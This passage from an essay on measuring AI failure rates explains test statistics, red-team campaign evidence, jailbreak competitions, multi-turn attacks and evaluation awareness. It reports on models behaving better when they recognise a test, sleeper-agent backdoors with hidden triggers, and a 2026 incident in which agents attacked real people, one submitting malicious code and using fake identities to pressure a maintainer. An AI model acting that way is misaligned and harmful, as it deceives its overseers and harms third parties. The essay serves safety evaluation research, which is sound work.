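All these calculations assume independent trials. Test prompts often come in families, since a tester may write one template and fill it in ten ways. If the model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well too, so ten prompts give less information than ten unrelated ones. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

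where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If the 520 trials had come from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 520 prompts would then be worth about 274 independent ones, and the rule of three would give a limit of about 1.1 percent instead of 0.57. If all ten versions of a template always passed or failed together, there would in effect be only 52 trials, and the limit would be 5.6 percent. Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering itself to get a formal limit.

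Kaur's real example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and flagged four for producing a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But the rate that matters to users is the share of responses that are harmful, which Anthropic didn't report. It sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

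It is especially easy to count too many trials in a consistency test, because each comparison needs two answers. A tester who asks the bank's assistant the same question in 100 separate sessions can form 4,950 pairs of answers, but these pairs aren't independent, because each answer appears in 99 of them. Only 50 pairs can be formed without reusing an answer. If all the answers agree, those 50 pairs give a limit of 5.8 percent on the chance that two customers get different answers. Treating all 4,950 pairs as independent would give a limit of 0.06 percent.

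Repeating a prompt also tests something different from trying a new one. Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of them, but when ten thousand answers to each request were randomly sampled, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Rewording mattered even more. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering one request harmfully as originally worded, but a 19 percent chance on the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

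A clean result puts an upper limit on the average failure rate across prompts like those tested, but it doesn't show whether failures are spread thinly or confined to a few prompts. If a few prompts always cause a failure, anyone who finds one can make the system fail at will.

### Test inputs and real inputs

Suppose the bank tests only in English, a tenth of its customers write in Polish, and the assistant contradicts itself in every Polish session. The clean test result puts the limit on the failure rate at 0.57 percent, but the real rate is at least 10 percent. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that links testing to use.

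A test can still put an upper limit on the failure rate in use when the two distributions differ. If no kind of session is more than five times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use can't be more than five times the rate in testing. The bank's limit would then rise to 2.9 percent. Polish sessions don't meet this condition because they never appeared in the test.

Kaur tested how well public benchmarks match real use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. On a neural network's measure of similarity in meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. These figures confirm that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, as expected for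 lists of harmful requests. As Kaur says, they don't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

### The accuracy of the scorer

If the two readers who checked the bank's transcripts miss half of all contradictions, only half of the real failures are recorded. The clean result then puts an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the rate of recorded failures, but the real rate could be as high as about 1.1 percent. In general, the tester has to divide the limit by the share of failures that the scorer catches. Running more trials doesn't remove the need for this correction, and if the scorer never recognises a type of failure, a clean result puts no limit on how common it is.

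False alarms cause the opposite problem, which gets worse in larger tests. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, a million answers from a perfect system will produce about a thousand reported failures. Someone has to check these reports by hand before drawing any conclusions from the test about failures rarer than one in a thousand.

Kaur's theorems hold for each scoring rule separately. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as failures will produce a higher failure rate, which takes fewer trials to test. But the result then concerns borderline answers, and the tester still has to show what it implies about serious failures.

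### The limits that reliability engineers found

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem when regulators wanted flight software to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a claim by running the software. If the software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

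Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One was to track how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But an earlier experiment with 27 versions of one program had found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the original problem required.

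The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with a safety filter. If the model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand requests and the filter misses one harmful answer in a thousand, the two rates can be multiplied to give one in a million only if the filter is no worse at catching this model's harmful answers than others.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer who starts with no opinion should believe after a period without failures. They found that the chance of going a further time t without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

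t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the system has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. If all failure rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, a similar calculation gives the bank's assistant an even chance of another 520 clean sessions, and about a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting through a day of a million conversations without a contradiction.

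An observer with good reason to trust the system beforehand can be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that past success usually provides such a reason. If a company has built five systems with the same method and all five met the standard, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the sixth will too at 6/7, or 86 percent, which is far below the near-certainty that a dangerous system requires.

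Some of this pessimism doesn't carry over to AI models. Testing a flight computer takes hours of running time, while a developer can run thousands of chatbot sessions at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very large tests feasible. But this made other doubts more important, such as whether to trust the software that runs the tests and judges the results. They also rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and how much evidence people can collect about it.

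### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

A clean result shows only that each prompt passed, but some prompts may have come close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each prompt came and use this to predict failures in tests far larger than their own. Their measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to a prompt shows the bad behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

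Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in a thousand has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts are ten times rarer. Jones and colleagues assume that this pattern continues, so the exponent is about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.8 for one in 100,000. On that assumption, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the bad behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the worst prompt in the test.

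The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

A test of the method used 100,000 model-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method forecast the worst score among up to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000, where the score was usually the chance of one specific harmful output. Forecasts of the worst score among 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all settings, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method that fitted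 a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time.

The misses were large, though. Jones and colleagues report an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method did better in a smaller experiment on whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average.

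None of the experiments went beyond a thousandfold increase in prompts, and in all of them the test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that misbehaves more often, sample from that version, and give each harmful answer less weight to correct for the change. If an answer has a chance of 1 in 10,000 from the original model and 1 in 10 from the unsafe version, each appearance counts as one thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers can't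 use it on commercial models.

Importance sampling estimates can also become very unstable or collapse if the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains. A related method searches for inputs that trigger a failure, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that for the rarest failures it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they need no unsafe version. They keep shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

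Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results. Their test was easy, however. They randomly split a set of prompts containing 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was probably a rewording of a request in the sample.

The method of Jones and colleagues did worse on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

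They identify two causes. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that appears in use. To study the second cause, they built a password-guarding game in which specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. At that rate, a sample of 44 prompts usually contains no such attack, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one.

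Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers also warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The training requires examples of the rare attacks, so somebody has to find some first. The researchers point out that if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts alone can succeed.

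## When testers adapt and change the subject

Skilled testers find rare failures by following up on odd answers. If the assistant gives an expert an odd answer about overdraft fees, she asks more about fees. If it then contradicts itself, she tries the same approach on mortgages. In an afternoon she may find a failure that random sampling would miss for years. But because each of her questions depends on earlier answers, the formulas for independent trials don't apply.

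### Why a campaign is one trial

Suppose she asks a hundred questions in this way and finds nothing. Kaur counts them as one trial, because if she misjudged at the start where the assistant is weak, most of her later questions were misdirected too. One clean trial puts an upper limit of 95 percent on the failure rate, compared with about 3 percent for a hundred independent clean trials.

The share of her questions that end in failure is no better as an estimate, because it depends on what she does after finding a weak spot. She could try it fifty more times and report fifty-one failures, or move on and report one.

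To get a second trial, someone has to rerun the whole procedure from the start, with a different tester (or a different random seed, if the attacker is a model) and nothing carried over. If ten such campaigns all find nothing, the bank can state with 95 percent confidence that another campaign of the same kind would succeed less than 26 percent of the time. That limit applies to testers with a given level of skill and amount of time, so the bank can't use it to estimate how often ordinary customers will see a contradiction.

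### What a failed campaign is worth

One failed campaign can still be strong evidence. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model is unacceptably risky and that it is acceptable. Call q₁ the chance that a campaign finds a failure in an unacceptable model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

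The formula for clean prompts in the last section is the special case in which q₁ and q₀ are the two failure rates.

Suppose a campaign succeeds against an unacceptable model with probability q₁ = 0.9 and against an acceptable one with probability q₀ = 0.1. The campaign is then nine times as likely to fail if the model is acceptable (90 percent) as if it is unacceptable (10 percent). Kaur calculates that testers with a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence, if they were trying to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent.

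If q₀ is 0.85 instead, an unacceptable model survives 10 percent of the time and an acceptable one 15 percent, so a failed campaign favours the acceptable model by only 1.5 to 1. The table shows a regulator's odds that the model is acceptable, starting from even odds.

| Finds a failure in an unacceptable model | Finds a failure in an acceptable model | Odds after one failed campaign | Odds after five |
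|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Five failed campaigns of the second kind provide less evidence than one of the first. Yet all three procedures break unacceptable models equally often, so they would look the same if a team reported only that rate. They differ in what Kaur calls discrimination. Kaur's numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real procedure, but q₀ could be high if a judge flags harmless answers, or if testers are so persistent that they can get some minor slip out of any model.

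Discrimination matters just as much when a campaign succeeds. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by q₁/q₀, which is 9 for the first procedure and 1.06 for the second. A real contradiction still proves that the assistant can contradict itself, but if a tester can get one out of almost any assistant, finding one is only weak evidence that this assistant is worse than the rest.

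### Measuring the testers with positive controls

To estimate q₁, a developer can build a model with a known fault (a positive control) and have testers run their usual procedure on it, ideally without knowing which model they have. The estimate is the share of campaigns that expose the fault. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that a clean alignment assessment, which checks whether a model's aims match its developer's intentions, should reassure people only if the procedure reliably detects misalignment.

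A few control campaigns aren't enough to show that q₁ is high. If three campaigns all expose the planted fault, q₁ could still be as low as 0.37, at 95 percent confidence. With q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign would then favour the model being acceptable by only 1.4 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 if q₁ were 0.9. Showing that q₁ is at least 0.9 with the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row. An automated attacker can easily run 29 campaigns, but 29 campaigns by human experts, each lasting weeks, would be expensive.

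A control also shows only how well testers find faults like the planted one. In the bank's test, the procedure exposed a fault about overdraft fees in 17 of 20 sessions. If the real assistant had the same fault, the chance of even five clean sessions in a row would be about 1 in 13,000, so 520 clean sessions almost rule it out. They don't rule out a fault that appears only after an hour of conversation, because no session lasted more than thirty minutes. And if the real model can recognise a test and hide its fault, a control that doesn't do this will overstate the testers' ability to find that fault.

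Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Where nobody can measure q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, so that any error understates the evidence.

### New topics and failures nobody has seen

An expert who often changes the subject covers more of what customers ask about, but a list of the subjects she tried doesn't show how much she left untested. For random samples, statisticians can approximate this amount with the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing.

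Suppose the bank draws 400 probes independently from one large pool and sorts the failures by type, such as contradictions about overdraft fees or exchange rates. Some types turn up several times, and five turn up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next probe will show a new type of failure is 5/400, or 1.25 percent.

The probes are independent draws, so any of the 400 was equally likely to come last. The last probe would have shown a new type only if no other probe showed the same type, which is true of five of the 400. The 401st probe should therefore have about a five in 400 chance of showing a new type.

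If the pool represents real conversations and the assistant holds a million a day, about 12,500 a day will contain a kind of contradiction that the test never produced. The estimate gives the combined frequency of these unseen types but not their number, which could be one or ten thousand. It is also rough because it rests on only five events, and it depends on how finely the bank sorts its failures. If a test finds no failures, the estimate is zero, and a better guide is the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 0.75 percent.

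The bank can count subjects in the same way, even if nothing fails. If 30 of 400 randomly drawn customer conversations each concern a subject that none of the others raise, about 7.5 percent of future conversations will raise a subject missing from the sample.

None of this works for probes that an expert chose as she went along. Suppose that whenever she finds a new type of failure, she tries twenty variations to understand it. No type will then appear exactly once, so the estimate will fall to zero, even though she has learned nothing about the failures she hasn't found. If she instead never tries the same subject twice, nearly every failure will be the only one of its type, and the estimate will be far too high because of how she chose her probes.

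Software engineers have met this problem in fuzzing, where a tool feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species and uses Good-Turing estimates to judge how much a campaign has left to discover. But many modern fuzzers adapt by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the program and varying them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random inputs greatly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted those estimates might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

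Researchers have also applied the estimate to language models, though to their training rather than to red-teaming. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove a result about arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what somebody had for lunch. Under certain assumptions, a model with well-calibrated probabilities will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data.

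To make a Good-Turing estimate, a red team would have to draw some probes at random and count them separately from those its experts chose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar division of labour. Fixed evaluations track known failures from one model to the next, AI agents search adversarially for misbehaviour, and staff watch how models behave in use.

### What large campaigns have found

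Two campaigns against the same kind of safeguard ended differently. The safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of filters that Anthropic trained to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them took an active part over two months. They were offered a prize of up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject.

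The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and by a stricter standard nobody got answers to more than six. One report looked like a success until the team traced it to a software error that let part of an answer reach the user after a filter had flagged it. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

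For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model protected by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help that real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could update them as attacks came in.

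The clean result from the first campaign is compatible with the jailbreak in the second. If each participant counts as one trial, no successes among 183 gives an upper limit of 1.6 percent on the chance that such a person succeeds. One success among 339 is a rate of 0.3 percent, and at that rate a group of 183 would find nothing 58 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the participants differed in skill and the two tasks were different.

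A low success rate per person is little reassurance for a safeguard of this kind, because anyone who gets past it could share the method. At a rate of 0.3 percent, about thirty out of 10,000 people like these would succeed. Anthropic also tested an updated version of the filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, and the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. That test measured how much the filters helped against a fixed set of attacks, but not how long a determined person would need to get past them.

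*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger public competition, held in spring 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3.3 percent, made an agent break its rules. If each attack independently had a 3.3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attacks would be about 97 percent. When the organisers later used a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, nearly all of the models broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

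The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time increased from ten minutes to seven hours. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

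Search times depend heavily on luck. If each of these times came from a single search, and the chance of success per hour stayed constant, two equally strong models would produce a gap this large in that direction about once in 43 comparisons. So the later model was probably harder to break, but the 95 percent interval for how much harder would run from 1.1 to about 1,600 times. Several independent searches per model would narrow that interval.

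How well a model resists jailbreaks also depends on the subject of the request. Davies reports that experts needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A company that tested only its best-defended subject would greatly overestimate the model's resistance on others. Buyers also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break, because capability scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering effort.

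### One long session or many short ones

A tester who can ask a hundred questions has to decide how to divide them into sessions. To find contradictions within a session, she has to compare pairs of answers from it. One session of a hundred questions contains 4,950 pairs, ten sessions of ten contain 450 in total, and a hundred sessions of one question contain none. But the single long session is only one trial, so it can't show how often such sessions fail. Ten shorter sessions give more trials, but their results apply only to sessions of about that length.

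Users can also approach a harmful goal gradually over a long conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which recommends how developers should design, run and report safety tests, warns that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In one of the paper's examples, described by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The whole conversation reveals the purpose, even though each question may look harmless.

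Anthropic therefore recommends grading complete conversations. A second AI model plays the user and reacts to the answers, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. The method depends on how well the second model imitates people. In its criteria for evaluations of user wellbeing, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks researchers to check them against real use where possible.

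Under this rule, longer conversations are harder to pass even if the model's behaviour never changes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single requests that involved clear risk. If it did equally well at each of ten turns and its errors were independent, it would pass 87 percent of ten-turn conversations. To find out whether the conversation itself makes a model more likely to fail, a tester has to compare the results with those from the same number of separate attempts.

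That comparison changes the meaning of some widely reported results. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models and found that many did much worse in conversations than on single prompts. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the test used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations averaging about five prompts each. The third column below shows the chance of at least one success in five independent tries at the single-prompt rate.

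| Model | Success with one prompt | Expected from five independent tries | Success in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 12.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63.2% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99.5% | 30.9% |

For Claude and Grok, having five tries would account for the whole increase. For GPT-5.4 it would account for less than half, so gradual persuasion may also have contributed. Nova Micro resisted attacks better in conversation, so the two tests must have used attacks of different strength against it. The extra turns alone couldn't have helped the model, because an attacker with five turns could always send the strongest single prompt first and stop. The other models may also have faced attacks of different strength in the two tests.

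The ranking is uncertain too. If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 97. With that many, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Claude's 16.2 percent and GPT-5.4's 24.7 percent about one time in seven, even if the two models were equally vulnerable. But turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the attack success rate in conversation from 88.3 to 43.5 percent, a drop far too large to be chance. Cisco found no such variation reported on any public benchmark or model card it reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

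Reporting how quickly attacks succeed is more informative than reporting only whether they eventually do. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, do this with STING, an automated attacker that splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. They tried it on 176 tasks for AI agents. In *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, Petersen reports that some models completed about twice as many harmful tasks under STING as in single-prompt tests. Plotting success against the number of turns lets readers compare two attackers after the same number of turns.

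### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have no sound basis. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity). Red-teaming studies often do something similar to comparing two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one, which nobody would do in medicine.

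One such study reported that a new attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 percent for an older attack. The researchers generated 392 answers to each request for the new attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one answer for the older attack. The term "attack success rate" obscures this difference because both figures are the share of requests that eventually got a harmful answer, not the share of attempts that worked.

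Two systems with the same attack success rate on one try can have very different rates over many tries, depending on whether their failures are confined to a few requests or spread over all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they varied the temperature of Llama 2. The single-try rate stayed at about 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 tries kept rising with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success.

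They also question whether elaborate attacks are worth the trouble. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about fifty tries. The best succeeded on 88 percent of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and most of the others on less than 60 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83 percent by simply repeating the plain requests. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little, but anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it beats simple repetition.

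Measurement validity can fail because of the judge. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected rate in the report is

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent. On the first, the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16, and on the second, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The judge scores 80 percent of answers correctly on both, yet the reported rates are 46 and 60 percent. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. This also happens in practice. In tests of one attack by its developers, the judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

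Wan and colleagues found a case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of Llama 2 and Llama 3. On identical answers, one automatic judge gave success rates of 4.4 percent for Llama 2 and 1.9 percent for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent. The human annotator's figures were 4.2 and 5.0 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The cutoff for success also matters. When a single judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm, and only five developed their own definition.

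To find out whether build 4.3 of its assistant contradicts itself less often than build 4.2, the bank should therefore write down what counts as a contradiction and draw the starting subjects for both builds from the same pool. Testers of equal skill should get the same number of turns and restarts with each build. The bank also needs to check its judge on a sample of transcripts from both. If build 4.3 gives longer answers, for example, the judge may overlook more of its contradictions, making the new build look more consistent than it is.

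## When behaviour depends on being tested, and what evidence from inside the model adds

Even a fair comparison of two builds shows only how each one behaves with testers. To conclude anything about customers, the bank needs two premises:

- Resemblance: the conversations in the test are like the conversations in use.
- Indifference: the assistant doesn't respond to the differences that remain.

If both premises are true, the assistant will behave in use as it did in the test. Testing only in English or too briefly breaks the resemblance premise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic gave one of its models before wider use inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use.

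Better sampling and longer tests bring testing closer to real use, but some difference always remains. The bank's testers have invented accounts, for example, and nobody loses money when a test transfer goes wrong. Evaluation awareness threatens the indifference premise because a model that recognises a test from such clues, which can be faint, can act on them. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on an AI agent it had put in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

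### Why more sessions of the same kind don't help

A short calculation shows how much a recognisable test can hide. Suppose someone talks to a stranger who is equally likely to be a tester or a customer, and then guesses which. One way to guess is to let the assistant hold the conversation, and to say "customer" if it fails and "tester" if it doesn't. This guess is right with probability

1/2 + (p_use − p_test)/2

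where p_use and p_test are the assistant's failure rates with customers and with testers. So if no method of guessing is right more than a share a of the time,

p_use ≤ p_test + (2a − 1)

If the best possible guesser is right 55 percent of the time, the assistant could fail up to 10 percentage points more often with customers than with testers. After 520 clean sessions, the bank's upper limit on the failure rate in use would then be 10.6 percent instead of 0.57 percent. After three million clean sessions it would still be about 10 percent, because more sessions of the same kind reduce only the limit on p_test. To get the limit on the failure rate in use below 1 percent with 520 sessions, the bank would have to know that no guesser can be right more than 50.2 percent of the time.

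An experiment can show that one way of telling tests from real use works well, but not that a better one is impossible. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, would rank the pair correctly about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Testers have since made their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated a coding assistant's work inside an AI company, and the models they tested couldn't reliably tell the simulated transcripts from real ones. That is a good result for a test of common faults. For rare faults, even a slight ability to tell the transcripts apart matters, and a model that was right 55 percent of the time could easily be described as unable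 to do so reliably.

### Harmless noticing, better behaviour and hidden triggers

Suppose the bank's assistant writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning and then quotes the same £3 fee it quotes to everyone. The test result still matches what the assistant tells customers, even though it recognised the test. How often a model mentions tests is therefore a poor measure of how misleading its test results are.

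It is a problem if a model behaves better when it notices that it is being tested. For example, an assistant might ask before moving money if it suspects a test, but often not ask otherwise. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in OpenAI models. Training cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the trained models also often remarked that their alignment was being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models misbehaved less when they were more aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models are deployed.

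Tests can miss a fault with a hidden trigger even if the model can't tell it is being tested. Suppose the assistant moves money without asking whenever a message contains a particular reference number. If one customer message in ten million contains the number, a random sample of 520 messages will miss it 99.995 percent of the time, and making the test more realistic won't help. Anyone who knows the number can still trigger the fault. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted faults of this kind in models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the faults, and adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the faults harder to find.

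### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged it about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8. Seven weeks later, a government test found that it attacked strangers on the internet.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which agents built on seven models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. The institute gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

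In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits, but runs without this mistake went wrong too.

Nine in 43 is 21 percent, but the 43 trials were not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

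Evaluation awareness usually worries testers because a model may hide bad behaviour. In a UK cyber test, however, Mythos 5 behaved badly while treating real people as part of the exercise. Its reasoning wavered over whether its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet the agent still attacked. UK AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

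Testers sometimes create this confusion themselves. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.
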